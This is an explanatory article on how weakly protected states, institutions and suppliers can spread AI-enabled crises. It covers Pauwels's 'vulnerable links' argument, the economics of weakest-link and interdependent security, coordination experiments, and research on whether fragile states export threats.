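# Vulnerable links: how weakly protected states, institutions and suppliers can spread AI-enabled crises

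## What a vulnerable link is and where the idea comes from

A vulnerable link is a state, institution or supplier whose weak protection lets harm reach others connected to it. A regional hospital with an old computer network can be a vulnerable link if other hospitals exchange patient records with it. So can a small software company with large customers, or a country whose police cannot pursue computer crime. The idea is part of the study of how crises spread, and it matters more as artificial intelligence (AI) makes hacking, forgery and some kinds of biological work cheaper and easier.

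Eleonore Pauwels applied the phrase to states in *The new geopolitics of converging risks* (2019), a report published by the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research. She forecast that states in the Global South would be the first targets in a new era of conflict over data and computer networks. Those struggling to build and secure their own AI capacity risked becoming "vulnerable links" or "ungoverned cyberspaces", and could end up as "a liability for a whole region".

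### What the claim amounts to

That passage makes one claim about who suffers and another about who spreads harm, and Pauwels was more confident in the first. She said without hedging that poorer states will be the first targets. She had explained why a few months earlier in the UN Chronicle, a United Nations magazine (2018). Powerful governments and large technology companies compete for data because AI systems need it, and those systems bring economic, medical and military advantage. A country with no such systems of its own becomes a source of data for others, who get the value from it. Pauwels called this "cyber-colonization".

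She was more careful about how harm spreads, writing only that weak states "could" become a liability. She explained the mechanism in *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli* (2019), a World Economic Forum article that introduced the UN report to a wider readership. Her main concern was data-poisoning, the corruption of data to deceive the people or programs that rely on it. She argued that states unable to prevent it could become "fertile operating grounds" for cyber mercenaries, terrorist groups and others, who would then degrade information that the rest of the world uses. She repeated the sentence almost word for word in *Cyber-biosecurity* (2021), a paper for a European centre in Helsinki that studies covert and mixed forms of attack. Neither text gives an example of a state that had already become such a base.

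The real events in the 2019 article are different. Facebook posts stirred up hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. In India, in the summer of 2018, false messages accusing certain groups of abducting children led to more than 30 deaths. Both countries suffered harm, but nothing in her account suggests that attackers used either one to reach a third country. The Indian messages also travelled over Facebook and WhatsApp, which have the same American owner, and this fits a rival explanation of where the danger lies at least as well as it fits hers.

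### AI convergence

Pauwels uses "AI convergence" to mean that AI is combining with other dual-use technologies, so that risks in one field spread to others. Dual-use technologies can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Pauwels lists cyber tools, biotechnology, robotics, additive manufacturing (3D printing) and affective computing, which is software that reads human emotion.

Pauwels's favourite example is an attack on hospital scans. In 2018 researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel built an attack that inserted false lung tumours into CT images, shaping each one to fit the patient's anatomy. According to Pauwels, it led to misdiagnosis more than 90% of the time. The attack exploited weak computer security and used an AI system to forge the images, but any injury would have been medical. An official who supervises only hospitals or only computer networks would miss part of the problem.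 Pauwels complains that most of the fields open to such attacks are governed separately.

Biology is her harder case. States have traditionally tried to contain biological weapons by controlling physical things such as equipment, materials and listed germs. These controls protect less than they used to, because much of the sensitive work is now done with data and automated laboratories accept instructions over the internet. She adds that the technologies are spreading beyond state control to a wide range of actors. A badly protected institution could therefore affect people who have no connection to it, because what an intruder finds there may be useful in an unrelated field.

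The idea of convergence predates Pauwels's report. In 2017, *Converging and emerging threats to health security* described synthetic biology, data science and computing as converging faster than the law could adapt. Other bodies use the word differently. The Future of Life Institute, in *AI Convergence*, uses it for AI amplifying biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, and says little about weak states. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats technology convergence as a trend for governments to promote. Pauwels also reports successes, such as software that diagnoses eye disease in parts of rural India with too few ophthalmologists, though India is also where people died because of the 2018 rumours.

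### The proposed remedy, and the kind of evidence behind it

Pauwels proposed that the UN build a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence. A strategic foresight team inside the UN would bring together governments, companies and other organisations, develop scenarios with them using a shared method, map who is developing which technologies, and suggest ways to use those technologies to prevent crises. She also recommended partnerships in which states interested in responsible AI would exchange data, talent, technology and security practices with countries in the Global South on terms that benefit both.

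An observatory helps people see trouble coming, but it doesn't repair hospital networks or train investigators. Of the two proposals, only the partnerships would strengthen a weak state, and they depend on the goodwill of the stronger partner. Pauwels herself had warned in the UN Chronicle that powerful states might prefer their own advantages and rules, and that large companies might see little value in a multilateral approach to technologies they consider lucrative.

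Pauwels's 2019 report was a foresight exercise and did not measure whether weak states spread harm. Foresight is organised thinking about possible futures, meant to help institutions prepare, and a scenario can be worth preparing for without being probable. The report offered an analysis of trends, a set of scenarios, principles for responsible use and a recommendation for an observatory. To measure whether weak states spread harm, a researcher would need a record of where each incident started, how well protected that place was and how far the damage went, and would then have to compare incidents that began in weakly protected places with those that began in well-protected ones. If half of all far-reaching breaches began in poorly protected organisations, that would show little unless the researcher also knew what share of all organisations are poorly protected.

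In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp (2024) made a related criticism of studies of whether the UN can prevent new risks from AI and converging technologies. They wrote that these studies rely on broad structures and scenario analysis and have not systematically examined which hazards and vulnerabilities existing rules cover. For the later *UN Global Risk Report*, which uses data from 2024, officials surveyed people in government, business, universities and civil society. According to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, more than 1,100 people in 136 countries answered, and they placed a breakdown of cybersecurity and harmful outcomes of AI among the risks that are very important and least prepared for. The survey collected informed opinions but did not count incidents. Researchers on fragile states have tried to improve on this.

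### Terms for following a crisis

Risk analysts in national security commonly break a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives clear definitions. Threat covers the actors who might cause harm, with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability is a weakness in a technical system, an institution, a piece of infrastructure or a set of rules that lets the threat through. Consequence is the resulting harm, which includes deaths and disruption and also lost trust. The usual formula multiplies them:

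Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

An invented example applies the formula to weak links. Suppose criminals attack a bank four times a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a success costs the bank $10 million. The bank's expected loss is 4 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $2 million a year. Criminals also attack one of the bank's small suppliers four times a year. Half of these attempts succeed, but each success costs the supplier only $100,000, so its expected loss is $200,000 a year and it has little reason to spend much on security. Now suppose that half of the breaches at the supplier spread to the bank. On average, two of the four attacks on the supplier succeed and one of those reaches the bank, which adds $10 million a year to the bank's expected loss. The bank's expected loss is now $12 million a year, and five-sixths of it comes through a supplier whose own expected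 loss is only $200,000.

The formula has a known flaw when the threat is an opponent who can adapt, because its terms are not independent. Criminals who learn that the supplier is easy to attack will attack it more often, so greater vulnerability raises the threat. The Federation of American Scientists expects AI to affect all three terms at once, because it may add to attackers' capabilities, make systems more opaque, and leave defenders less time to respond.

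A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each failure helps cause the next, as when a power cut stops the pumps in a tunnel, the tunnel floods, and the water ruins the telephone cables inside it. In a common-mode failure, many parties fail at once because they rely on the same component. If every shop in a street has the same faulty lock, a burglar who can open one can open them all, though no break-in causes the next. Cutting the connections between the victims would stop a cascade but not a common-mode failure. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, rather than just one member, stops working. Either kind of failure can cause this.

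A crisis that begins at a weak point has up to three stages: entry, when harm gets in; transmission, when it spreads to connected parties; and escalation, when it grows into a wider political, economic or military crisis. For example, a thief might steal a customs broker's password (entry) and use it to jam the port's systems (transmission), and the government might then blame a neighbour and close the border (escalation). Most chains stop early, as most stolen passwords never lead to a disrupted port or a closed border.

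In an article for the World Economic Forum, Pauwels's main scenario has attackers corrupt data in automated biological production, release a drug-resistant germ, and then frighten the public with false stories about medicines. She called this "likely" but gave no probability. Although it resembles a cascade, the scenario is a campaign, because the attackers must act again at each step, with fresh skill and access, and the campaign fails if any step fails. A cascade needs no further help once it has started. The scenario also doesn't require a weak state. These cases are distinct in the formal models that researchers use for chains of failure.

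### Target, route and base

A weak point can play three roles, and writers on the subject often shift between them. It is a target when it suffers the harm itself, as when a thief robs a house with a broken lock. It is a route when harm passes through it to someone else, as when a tenant props open the street door of a block of flats and a thief gets in to rob the neighbours. It is a base when attackers work from it, as when a gang keeps its tools in an empty house and sets out from there each night.

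Whether a vulnerable link is a target, a route or a base affects who bears the loss and who has a motive to act. The owner of a target bears the loss and will want better security. The owner of a route may lose nothing and may never learn what happened. The people in charge of a base may be unable to evict the gang, or may be taking a share of its proceeds.

The roles also call for different evidence. Pauwels's "first targets" is a claim about suffering, which she supports well in the World Economic Forum's *What's needed to prevent cyberbiosecurity threats and protect vulnerable countries* (2020). She pointed out that where critical infrastructure is already failing, an attack on hospitals or the power grid could be devastating. But the attack would not necessarily spread across borders. "Operating grounds" is a claim about where attackers are based, and there the quality of policing may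 matter more than the quality of computers. A gang wants reliable connections and police who will leave it alone, and the poorest countries may offer only the second. Pauwels did not specify whether "a liability for a whole region" refers to a route or a base.

Pauwels's best example of a route does not involve a fragile state. In December 2020, IBM researchers exposed a phishing campaign against organisations that keep COVID-19 vaccines cold during transport. The attackers used deceptive messages to try to steal the logins of executives and officials. Pauwels suggested that their ultimate aim could have been to learn how the vaccine was shipped, stored and delivered.

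### The edge or the centre

Pauwels sees the danger in weak members, whose poor defences expose everyone they are connected to. A competing view sees it in hubs, the providers or systems that very many others depend on, such as cloud companies or payment networks. Hubs are usually rich and well defended, but the argument is that this helps less than it seems to, because the rare failure of a hub reaches everybody at once and is often a common-mode failure.

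Governments have also begun to worry about depending on the countries that dominate AI. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* describes a growing number of countries that regard overreliance on others for AI as a vulnerability and want alternatives, even ones that perform less well. Chatham House also notes that most of the investment, computing power and talent behind the most advanced AI remains in the United States and China, though its researchers think the field may fragment. On this view, a small country is exposed because its suppliers are strong and it has no alternative to them. Some of Pauwels's own work is consistent with this view, since she counted it as a severe vulnerability that hospitals and biotechnology supply chains depend on energy companies, data centres and information networks.

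If the danger lies at the edge of the network, the most far-reaching incidents should begin with poorly protected members, and spending on the weakest should protect many others. If it lies at the centre, the widest damage should come from failures of large providers, however well protected the members around them are. Aid to weak states would then still be worth giving for their own sake, but it would do little for anyone else, and spare capacity and alternatives to the large providers would be a better investment.

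A weak party endangers others only if it is connected to them, so a ministry with poor security and few links abroad is mostly a danger to itself. Cases are harder to classify when a weak party has privileged access to a strong one, such as a small contractor that can get into a large cloud company's systems. The contractor's poor protection lets the attacker in, and the cloud company's reach determines how many people suffer. Such an incident can be explained by the contractor's weakness or by the cloud company's central position. It therefore helps to ask whether the damage would have stayed small if the contractor had had better security, or if fewer customers had depended entirely on the cloud company.

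## Why weak points persist when everyone would gain from fixing them

In the example of the bank and its small supplier, the supplier's weak security mostly harmed the bank. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and externalities account for a good deal of neglect. But weak points also persist among parties who would all be better off, even after paying the full cost, if all of them protected themselves. Each one holds back because it expects the others to do the same. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, starting with a story about an island.

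### The island and its dykes

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each citizen decides how high a dyke to build along their own stretch of coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods everybody, so a three-metre dyke gives its owner no more protection than a neighbour's one-metre dyke. Protection on Anarchia is a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on whoever contributes least.

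Hirshleifer compared this minimum rule with two others. Under the sum rule, contributions add up, as when townspeople all carry stones to a single wall. Under the maximum rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when a town has several rings of wall and the highest one keeps the attacker out. Computer security can involve more than one rule at a time. When a widely used program has a flaw, one good fix from one company is enough for everyone (the maximum rule). But each user then has to install it, and a network may be only as safe as a user who hasn't (the minimum rule).

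The usual worry about shared goods is free riding. Under the sum rule, someone who does no work on the town wall can still shelter behind it. On Anarchia, Hirshleifer's imagined island, anyone who builds a low dyke floods their own land as well as their neighbours'. Hirshleifer therefore expected people to provide weakest-link goods efficiently, as Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013) recount in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*.

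Many outcomes are stable. Suppose every citizen would willingly build to three metres if the rest did. If they all build to three metres, nobody gains by building higher or lower. The same is true if they all build to two metres, or don't build at all. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Hirshleifer's correction to his original paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), placed the outcome at the top of the stable range, which suits everyone best. People who build in turn, each watching the last, have good reason to get there, but it is less clear that people who build at the same time will.

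### The least willing member

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems that several people have to keep running. Each party i values a working system at v_i, and each unit of its effort x_i costs it c_i. Under the minimum rule the chance P that the system works depends on the lowest effort, so with two parties the payoff to each is

P(min(x₁, x₂)) × v_i − c_i × x_i

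Each party raises its effort until another unit would cost more than the benefit it brings, and no party gains by exceeding the lowest effort among the others. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, v_i/c_i, therefore stops first, and the others have no reason to go further.

In an invented example, a rich state and a poor state share a payment system that each values at 100. Each unit of effort a state makes removes about 63% of the remaining chance that its part fails, so its reliability is P = 1 − e^(−x), where x is its effort. A state that values the system at v and pays c per unit of effort will want a reliability of 1 − c/v. Effort costs the rich state 5 a unit, because it has trained staff, and costs the poor state 25. The rich state therefore wants 95% reliability and the poor state 75%, and the system is only as reliable as its weaker part, so it is 75% reliable. The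 best level for the two together is 85%, which would leave the rich state better off by about 7.4 and the poor state worse off by about 2.8. The poor state is acting sensibly when it stops at 75%, so explaining the danger to it won't help. If the rich state paid it 5 to reach 85%, both would be better off.

If a third state joins and its effort costs 40 a unit, reliability falls to 60%. Varian shows more generally that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as members with differing costs join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost. If the members are identical, their number makes no difference. Under the sum rule, where reliability depends on total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others contribute nothing, so a new member can raise reliability but not lower it.

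### Two neighbours who would both gain

The poor state in that example loses by doing more. In *Interdependent Security*, written soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) described a trap that catches even two identical parties. They wrote about airlines that can check their own passengers' bags but accept unchecked bags from each other. They called the problem interdependent security, meaning that one party's safety depends on whether the others also protect themselves.

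Kunreuther and Heal's game also works with two neighbouring states. An unprotected state faces a 10% chance each year (p = 0.1) of a crisis that starts at home and costs it 1,000 (L). An unprotected neighbour adds a 20% chance (q = 0.2) that a crisis comes across the border, at the same cost. Protection costs 95 a year (c). It prevents crises that start at home and stops a state from passing harm on, but it doesn't stop harm from arriving. A second crisis in the same year adds nothing to the loss, an assumption they made with terrorism in mind, where one bomb can ruin an airline.

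The expected yearly cost to each state is then:

| | B protects itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects itself** | A pays 95, B pays 95 | A pays 295, B pays 100 |
| **A does not** | A pays 100, B pays 295 | A pays 280, B pays 280 |

The 295 is the cost of protection plus 20% of 1,000. The 280 is 100 for the danger at home plus 90% of 200 for the danger from abroad. The 200 is reduced because a foreign crisis matters only if the state has not already had one of its own.

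If B protects itself, A loses 95 with protection and 100 without, so A protects itself too. If B does not, A loses 295 with protection and 280 without, so it doesn't protect itself either. This gives two Nash equilibria, one in which both states protect themselves and lose 95 each, and one in which neither does and they lose 280 each. Two governments that correctly judge their own interests can stay in the worse one indefinitely.

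A state will protect itself whatever its neighbour does only if

c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < pL(1 − q)

With these numbers the limit is 80. Protection against crises that start at home is worth 100 to a state on its own but only 80 to a state next to an unprotected neighbour, because in one year in five the neighbour's crisis would have done the damage anyway.

A small subsidy to one state is enough to make both protect themselves. Suppose a donor gives A just over 15, which cuts its cost of protection to a little under 80. A is then better off protected whatever B does. B can see this, and because its yearly cost next to a protected neighbour is 95 with protection and 100 without, it protects itself without a subsidy. The two states' combined yearly cost falls from 560 to 190. If they trust each other, the donor can then stop paying, because neither gains by dropping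 its protection while the other keeps it up. A tax of just over 15 on an unprotected state would give it the same incentive.

The result depends heavily on what protection costs:

| Yearly cost of protection | What the two states do | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Both protect themselves | Nothing is needed |
| 80 to 100 | Both do or neither does | A subsidy to one state, or a promise the other believes |
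| 100 to 280 | Neither does, though both would gain | Lasting payments or an enforced rule |
| Above 280 | Neither does | Nothing, as protection costs more than it saves |

When protection costs between 100 and 280, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better unprotected even when its neighbour is protected. A one-off subsidy has no lasting effect in that range. A small push can lead to lasting protection only when the cost is between 80 and 100, and the example's cost of 95 was chosen to fall in that range.

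The width of that band also depends on how easily harm spreads, and the trap arises only when a neighbour is quite likely to pass harm on. Kunreuther and Heal introduce q as the chance that a dangerous bag moves to another airline once the first has accepted it, but their payoffs treat it as the overall chance of harm from the other airline. Under the first definition, the danger from a neighbour would be 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, and the limit would rise from 80 to 98. At a cost of 95, both states would then protect themselves without any push.

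### More than two parties

With n parties, Kunreuther and Heal assume that a dangerous bag moves only once and is equally likely to reach any other airline. The expected loss that the other n − 1 unprotected parties inflict on a protected one is then

X = L × [1 − (1 − q/(n − 1))^(n−1)]

and a party protects itself regardless of the others if c < p(L − X). For ten parties X comes to about 183, which puts the limit at 81.7. The working paper prints 18.4 for X, and 18.6 a few pages later, apparently because the printed figures are X already multiplied by p.

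The limit is almost the same for ten parties as for two, but getting all ten to protect themselves takes a larger subsidy. Subsidizing one state in ten leaves the other nine facing almost as much danger as before. If protection costs 95, a state will pay for it unaided only when no more than two of the others remain unprotected. A donor would therefore have to subsidize seven of the ten before the last three would protect themselves.

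The problem is worse in computer networks. A dangerous bag can destroy only one aircraft, but Kunreuther and Heal point out that a hacker who gets into one machine on a network can often reach all the others. The expected loss from nine unprotected neighbours then becomes L × [1 − (1 − q)⁹], or about 866, and the most the tenth state would pay for protection falls to 13.4. It will pay 95 only if all nine others have already protected themselves. As the network grows without end, this limit falls to zero, so no party would pay anything for protection unless it expected the others to protect themselves too.

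Kunreuther and Heal explain why private arrangements are unlikely to provide these payments. An insurer covers its own customers' losses whoever caused them, so it gives no discount for protecting people it doesn't insure, although a single insurer covering everyone would. Courts could make careless parties pay for the damage they cause elsewhere, but it is often hard to prove where the damage came from. Varian adds that under the minimum rule, if the rich state had to compensate the poor one after every failure, the poor state would have no reason to make any effort, and the system would fail. He proposes setting a standard of care and charging only those who fall below it. However, states are seldom subject to a court that could enforce such a standard.

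Kunreuther and Heal were more hopeful about associations. An airline association could require its members to screen all bags and let them refuse transfers from airlines that don't. This would put pressure on an outside airline only if it needed those transfers.

### What people do in the laboratory

Knowing that a game has a good and a bad equilibrium isn't enough to predict which one people will reach, so economists have had volunteers play weakest-link games for money.

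In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules. When subjects moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum rule. When subjects made simultaneous sealed bids, they only partly reached the efficient result. Cartwright and colleagues treat the experiment as confirming Hirshleifer's optimism for two-player games.

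Larger groups did much worse. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put students in groups of 14 to 16. Each round, every student privately chose an effort from 1 to 7. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents. The students couldn't talk, and after each round they learned the group's lowest choice. Crawford (1991) gives the design and results in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*.

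Choices varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72% of the students were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% were choosing 7. When they restored the cost, 84% were at the lowest effort within five rounds.

Pairs playing under the same rules behaved differently. When the same two students stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but Crawford reports no clear trend when partners changed every round.

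Larger groups may find it harder to cooperate because each student has to be more confident in every other student. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, a student should choose 7 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, the student has to think the partner is more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 15, the student has to be about 95% sure of each of the 14 others. The students understood the game but couldn't be sure what the others would do, a problem Crawford calls strategic uncertainty.

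Economists disagree about how much weight to give the collapse of efficient play in larger groups. Cartwright and colleagues describe efficient play as holding up with three players and breaking down with more. They tested a remedy in groups of four by having one player choose first, in public. Some groups followed a leader's good example and reached high effort, but most stayed low, and it made no difference whether the leader had volunteered. The researchers mostly blamed the leaders, who often chose too little effort themselves.

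Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the experiments up to then and were more optimistic. Researchers had reproduced the collapse many times, in groups of 6 to 14, but had also found many ways to prevent it. Coordination improved when players could talk before play, effort costs were lower, rewards for success were bigger, there were more rounds, or partners stayed the same. One researcher started with a small group whose members had learned to trust each other, then added people slowly and showed each newcomer the group's record. The group could keep coordinating well as it grew. Devetag and Ortmann concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory.

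Governments talk to each other constantly and deal with the same neighbours for decades, so two or three bordering states should behave more like the stable pairs in the experiments than the large groups that couldn't communicate. Thousands of firms connected through software they didn't choose look more like the large groups. But every student in the experiments had the means to choose 7, saw the lowest choice after each round, and had the same costs as everyone else. The results therefore show how mistrust affects equals, and are little help in understanding a government that would like to do more but lacks the money.

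### How well the games fit states

Weak points can also persist because protection costs some states more than others. Suppose it costs a rich state 60 and a poor neighbour 150, with the other numbers as before. The rich state protects itself even if its neighbour does not, because 60 + 200 is less than 280. The poor state does not protect itself, even though its neighbour is protected, because 150 is more than the 100 it would save. It stays weak unless somebody pays it to protect itself. The rich state could pay it a little over 50 a year and save 200. Kunreuther and Heal also cite evidence that short-sightedness and tight budgets keep people from buying protection that would pay for itself, and they suggest long-term loans.

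Protection is also never complete. If it stops only nine in ten of the crises that start at home, and nine in ten of those that would cross the border, it is worth about 88 to a state whose neighbour is protected and 72 to a state whose neighbour is not. At a cost of 95, neither state would protect itself, though each would face expected costs, including protection, of about 125 if both did and 280 if neither did. Both states protecting themselves is then no longer a stable outcome, and a donor would have to keep paying both. A small push is enough in the original example only because protection there works perfectly.

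Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, challenged the example of an island where each owner's safety depends on his neighbour's dyke. A worried owner can build a dyke all the way around his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. On a square island split between two owners, this lengthens his dyke from two side-lengths of the island to three, so he pays half as much again and no longer depends on his neighbour. Brooks found the same weakness in the other stock examples. Wartime convoys, often described as only as fast as their slowest ship, left ships with engine trouble behind, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone because she was fast enough to escape submarines.

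States can also protect themselves from a weakly protected neighbour by inspecting what arrives from it or by cutting the connection. The airline El Al checked transferred bags as well as its own. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in a more general paper also titled *Interdependent Security*, treat this as a separate kind of game, like vaccination, in which a party that pays for protection is fully safe. The incentives then reverse, because each party has less reason to protect itself the more the others do, and getting a few to act doesn't lead the rest to follow. Most airlines didn't copy El Al because checking transferred bags took too long. Whether states can do the same depends on what it would cost them to inspect everything a weakly protected neighbour sends, or to do without it.

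Heal and Kunreuther's main historical case is the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. By their account, in December 1988 terrorists in Malta checked in a bag containing a bomb on an airline with minimal security. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and again at London's Heathrow, where it went onto flight 103. Malta was the weak point, but staff at Frankfurt and Heathrow, two of Europe's largest airports, also let the bag through because they assumed someone had inspected it at the start. An inspection at either hub would have done as much good as one in Malta.

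The basic game also treats danger as a matter of chance, whereas attackers choose where to strike. Kunreuther and Heal discuss a burglar choosing among identical houses. If one of ten owners puts up an alarm and a sign, the burglar goes elsewhere and the risk to each of the others rises from one in ten to one in nine. In 2004 they argued that this makes general improvement easier, because the greater risk gives the remaining unprotected parties more reason to act. That is a fair argument for parties able to act, but a state that can't protect itself will receive more of the attackers its neighbours have driven off.

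Many shared goods are only partly weakest-link. Hirshleifer's correction offers a formula for the cases in between:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The shared benefit is a weighted sum of the contributions, with smaller weights on larger contributions. If all the weights equal 1, this is the sum rule. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of zero, it is the minimum rule. Suppose three states contribute 2, 6 and 10 to tracking disease outbreaks, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The shared benefit is 7.5. Another unit of effort from the weakest state adds 1, and another unit from the strongest adds 0.25. Helping the weakest state still gives the most benefit for the money if a unit costs about the same everywhere, but not if it costs five times as much in the weakest state.

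### Whom to pay first

Because parties differ, Heal and Kunreuther don't treat them all alike. They look for the smallest critical coalition, which is the smallest group whose decision to protect itself would lead everyone else to do the same.

In their example, three airlines each stand to lose 1,000 from a bomb. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10% risk of a bomb in their own bags and pass a 10% risk to each of the others. Airline 3 has a 20% risk in its own bags and passes a 30% risk to each of the others. Screening costs 85 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 200 for airline 3. While airline 3 stays unprotected, airlines 1 and 2 would pay at most 63 for screening, so nobody screens. The expected losses are then 433 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 352 for airline 3. If a regulator makes airline 3 screen its bags, the most that airlines 1 and 2 would pay rises to 90, so they start screening too and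 all three end up better off. Airlines 1 and 2 could even pay airline 3 to start screening.

The airlines can also start screening one after another. If airline 2's screening cost is 95 instead of 85, only airline 1 follows airline 3 at first. Once airlines 1 and 3 are both screening, the most that airline 2 would pay rises to 100, so it starts screening too.

Heal and Kunreuther show that, under some simplifying assumptions, mainly that each party's neglect hurts all the others equally, the smallest coalition consists of the parties that do the most harm to others. They also conclude that this coalition is the cheapest to pay, but their proof doesn't quite establish that. It shows only that the cheapest coalition has no member it could do without, and two parties who need little persuading might together replace one who needs a lot, for less money.

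This ranking is based on the harm a party passes on, so poverty or poor defences alone don't put a party near the top. A large, careless and well-connected carrier would rank first even if it were rich. The economics of weak links therefore partly supports the rival view that the dangerous points are the hubs.

Tipping also requires that a second crisis in the same year do less damage than the first. In the two-state game, if the second cost another full 1,000, an unprotected state beside an unprotected neighbour would lose 300 instead of 280. Protection would then be worth 100 to it whatever the neighbour did, and the trap would disappear. The assumption fits a single catastrophe that could ruin a country, but it fits ordinary computer crime poorly, because a ministry that loses its files in March can lose them again in June. When losses can repeat like this, one state's improvement won't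 prompt its neighbours to follow. Anyone who wants them to do more for the sake of others will have to pay or compel them, and may have to keep doing so.

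## Which countries and organisations are weak points, and how well this can be measured

To pay for protection where it does the most good, a donor has to know which states are weak and which of those pass harm on to others. American officials thought they knew after September 11, 2001, when al-Qaeda attacked from Afghanistan, one of the world's poorest countries. President George W. Bush concluded that failing states now threatened the United States more than conquering ones did, and by 2003 the CIA had listed about 50 lawless zones. In 2004 Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, warned that "our defenses are only as strong as their weakest link", which applies the rule of Hirshleifer's island to the whole world.

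### Do fragile states export danger?

Stewart Patrick (2006), in *Weak States and Global Threats*, found little evidence behind these policies. Officials reasoned from single cases, such as al-Qaeda in Afghanistan or cocaine in Colombia, and rarely asked which weak states were linked to which threats. Patrick tried to answer that question in his book *Weak Links* (2011). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt* from the book describes his method and findings.

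He and Susan Rice, a former American diplomat, built an Index of State Weakness. It uses 20 indicators to rank 141 developing countries on how well they keep people safe, run legitimate institutions, support economic growth, and provide services such as health and education. Patrick then used worldwide data and country studies to see whether the states near the bottom of the ranking were also the main sources of five dangers.

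| Danger | Tie to state weakness | Where the danger was as great or greater |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Weak states can offer shelter and training grounds, but most have no international terrorists | Weak but working states such as Pakistan and Kenya |
| Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Few weak states have or want them; North Korea and Pakistan are the exceptions | Russia, Iran and Syria |
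| Organised crime | Close for some drug production, arms trafficking and piracy; not obvious for money laundering or human trafficking; marginal for cybercrime | Countries with working banks and transport, and corrupt officials |
| Interrupted energy supplies | Real, and likely to grow | Venezuela, Iran and Russia |
| Infectious disease | No consistent pattern worldwide | Better-run developing countries with many links abroad and gaps in public health |

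Coggins (2014), reviewing the book in *Strong States, Weak States, and Nontraditional Threats*, reports that only drug and arms trafficking, piracy and some disease outbreaks were more common among weak states.

Criminals and terrorists did best in states in the middle of the ranking because they need some of what a working state provides. Drug profits have to go through a bank, and the weakest states have few banks. Patrick (2017), in *Civil Wars & Transnational Threats*, describes intercepted messages in which al-Qaeda's men in Somalia in the early 1990s complained repeatedly about how hard it was to raise money, communicate and travel in a country without a government.

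A simple invented model shows how states of medium strength can pass on the most harm. Let a state's strength s run from 0 to 1, so that its weakness is 1 − s, and suppose that its connections to the rest of the world also equal s. If the harm it passes on is its weakness multiplied by its connections, that harm is s(1 − s), which is 0.09 for a very weak state (s = 0.1), 0.25 for a medium-strength one (s = 0.5) and 0.09 for a strong one (s = 0.9). A donor who ranked these states by weakness alone would put the very weak state first, although the medium-strength one passes on more harm.

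Patrick's view that weak states are marginal to cybercrime may be out of date. He took this view in 2011 and said much the same about war-torn states in 2017, reasoning that criminals need modern telecommunications. But 2.5 billion people have come online since 2015, according to the *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In the model, if connections run ahead of good government and equal √s instead of s, the most dangerous level of state strength falls from 0.5 to one third. Patrick's ranking also leaves out rich countries, so it can't show whether developing countries as a group export more danger than rich ones.

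Some of the spillovers he found were serious. By his account, Nigeria's government failed to enforce a national immunisation programme in 2005, and polio spread across much of Africa and on to Yemen, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia. As a vulnerable link, Nigeria was a route, while Afghanistan in 2001 was a base whose Taliban government had welcomed al-Qaeda.

Patrick distinguishes between unable and unwilling states throughout his work. In 2006 he sorted weak states by capacity and will. Mozambique and East Timor were willing but lacked the means, Burma and Zimbabwe had the means but not the will, and Haiti and Sudan lacked both. At the time he thought epidemics were mostly a problem of capacity. By 2011 he had concluded that a government's will often mattered more, and that concealing an outbreak could be as dangerous as having run-down clinics. Money and training help a state like Mozambique,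 as they would help the poor state in the payment-system example, but they do much less where officials profit from the problem.

### Who governs "ungoverned" places

Pauwels's phrase "ungoverned cyberspaces" echoes "ungoverned spaces", a term American defence planners used for places where terrorists and criminals could settle. Keister (2014), in *The Illusion of Chaos*, argued that the older term was wrong because groups other than the state govern these places. Gangs in Brazilian and Jamaican slums resolve disputes and provide some schooling and jobs, and community groups on Somalia's borders have reduced violence and managed trade. Governments often leave such places alone because taking control would require a lot of resources and bring little benefit. A foreign power that pushes a government to move in can upset the bargains that were keeping the peace. Clunan and Trinkunas, in *Ungoverned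 Spaces*, also challenged the term, with studies of southern Lebanon, Brazil's slums and the Pashtun tribes.

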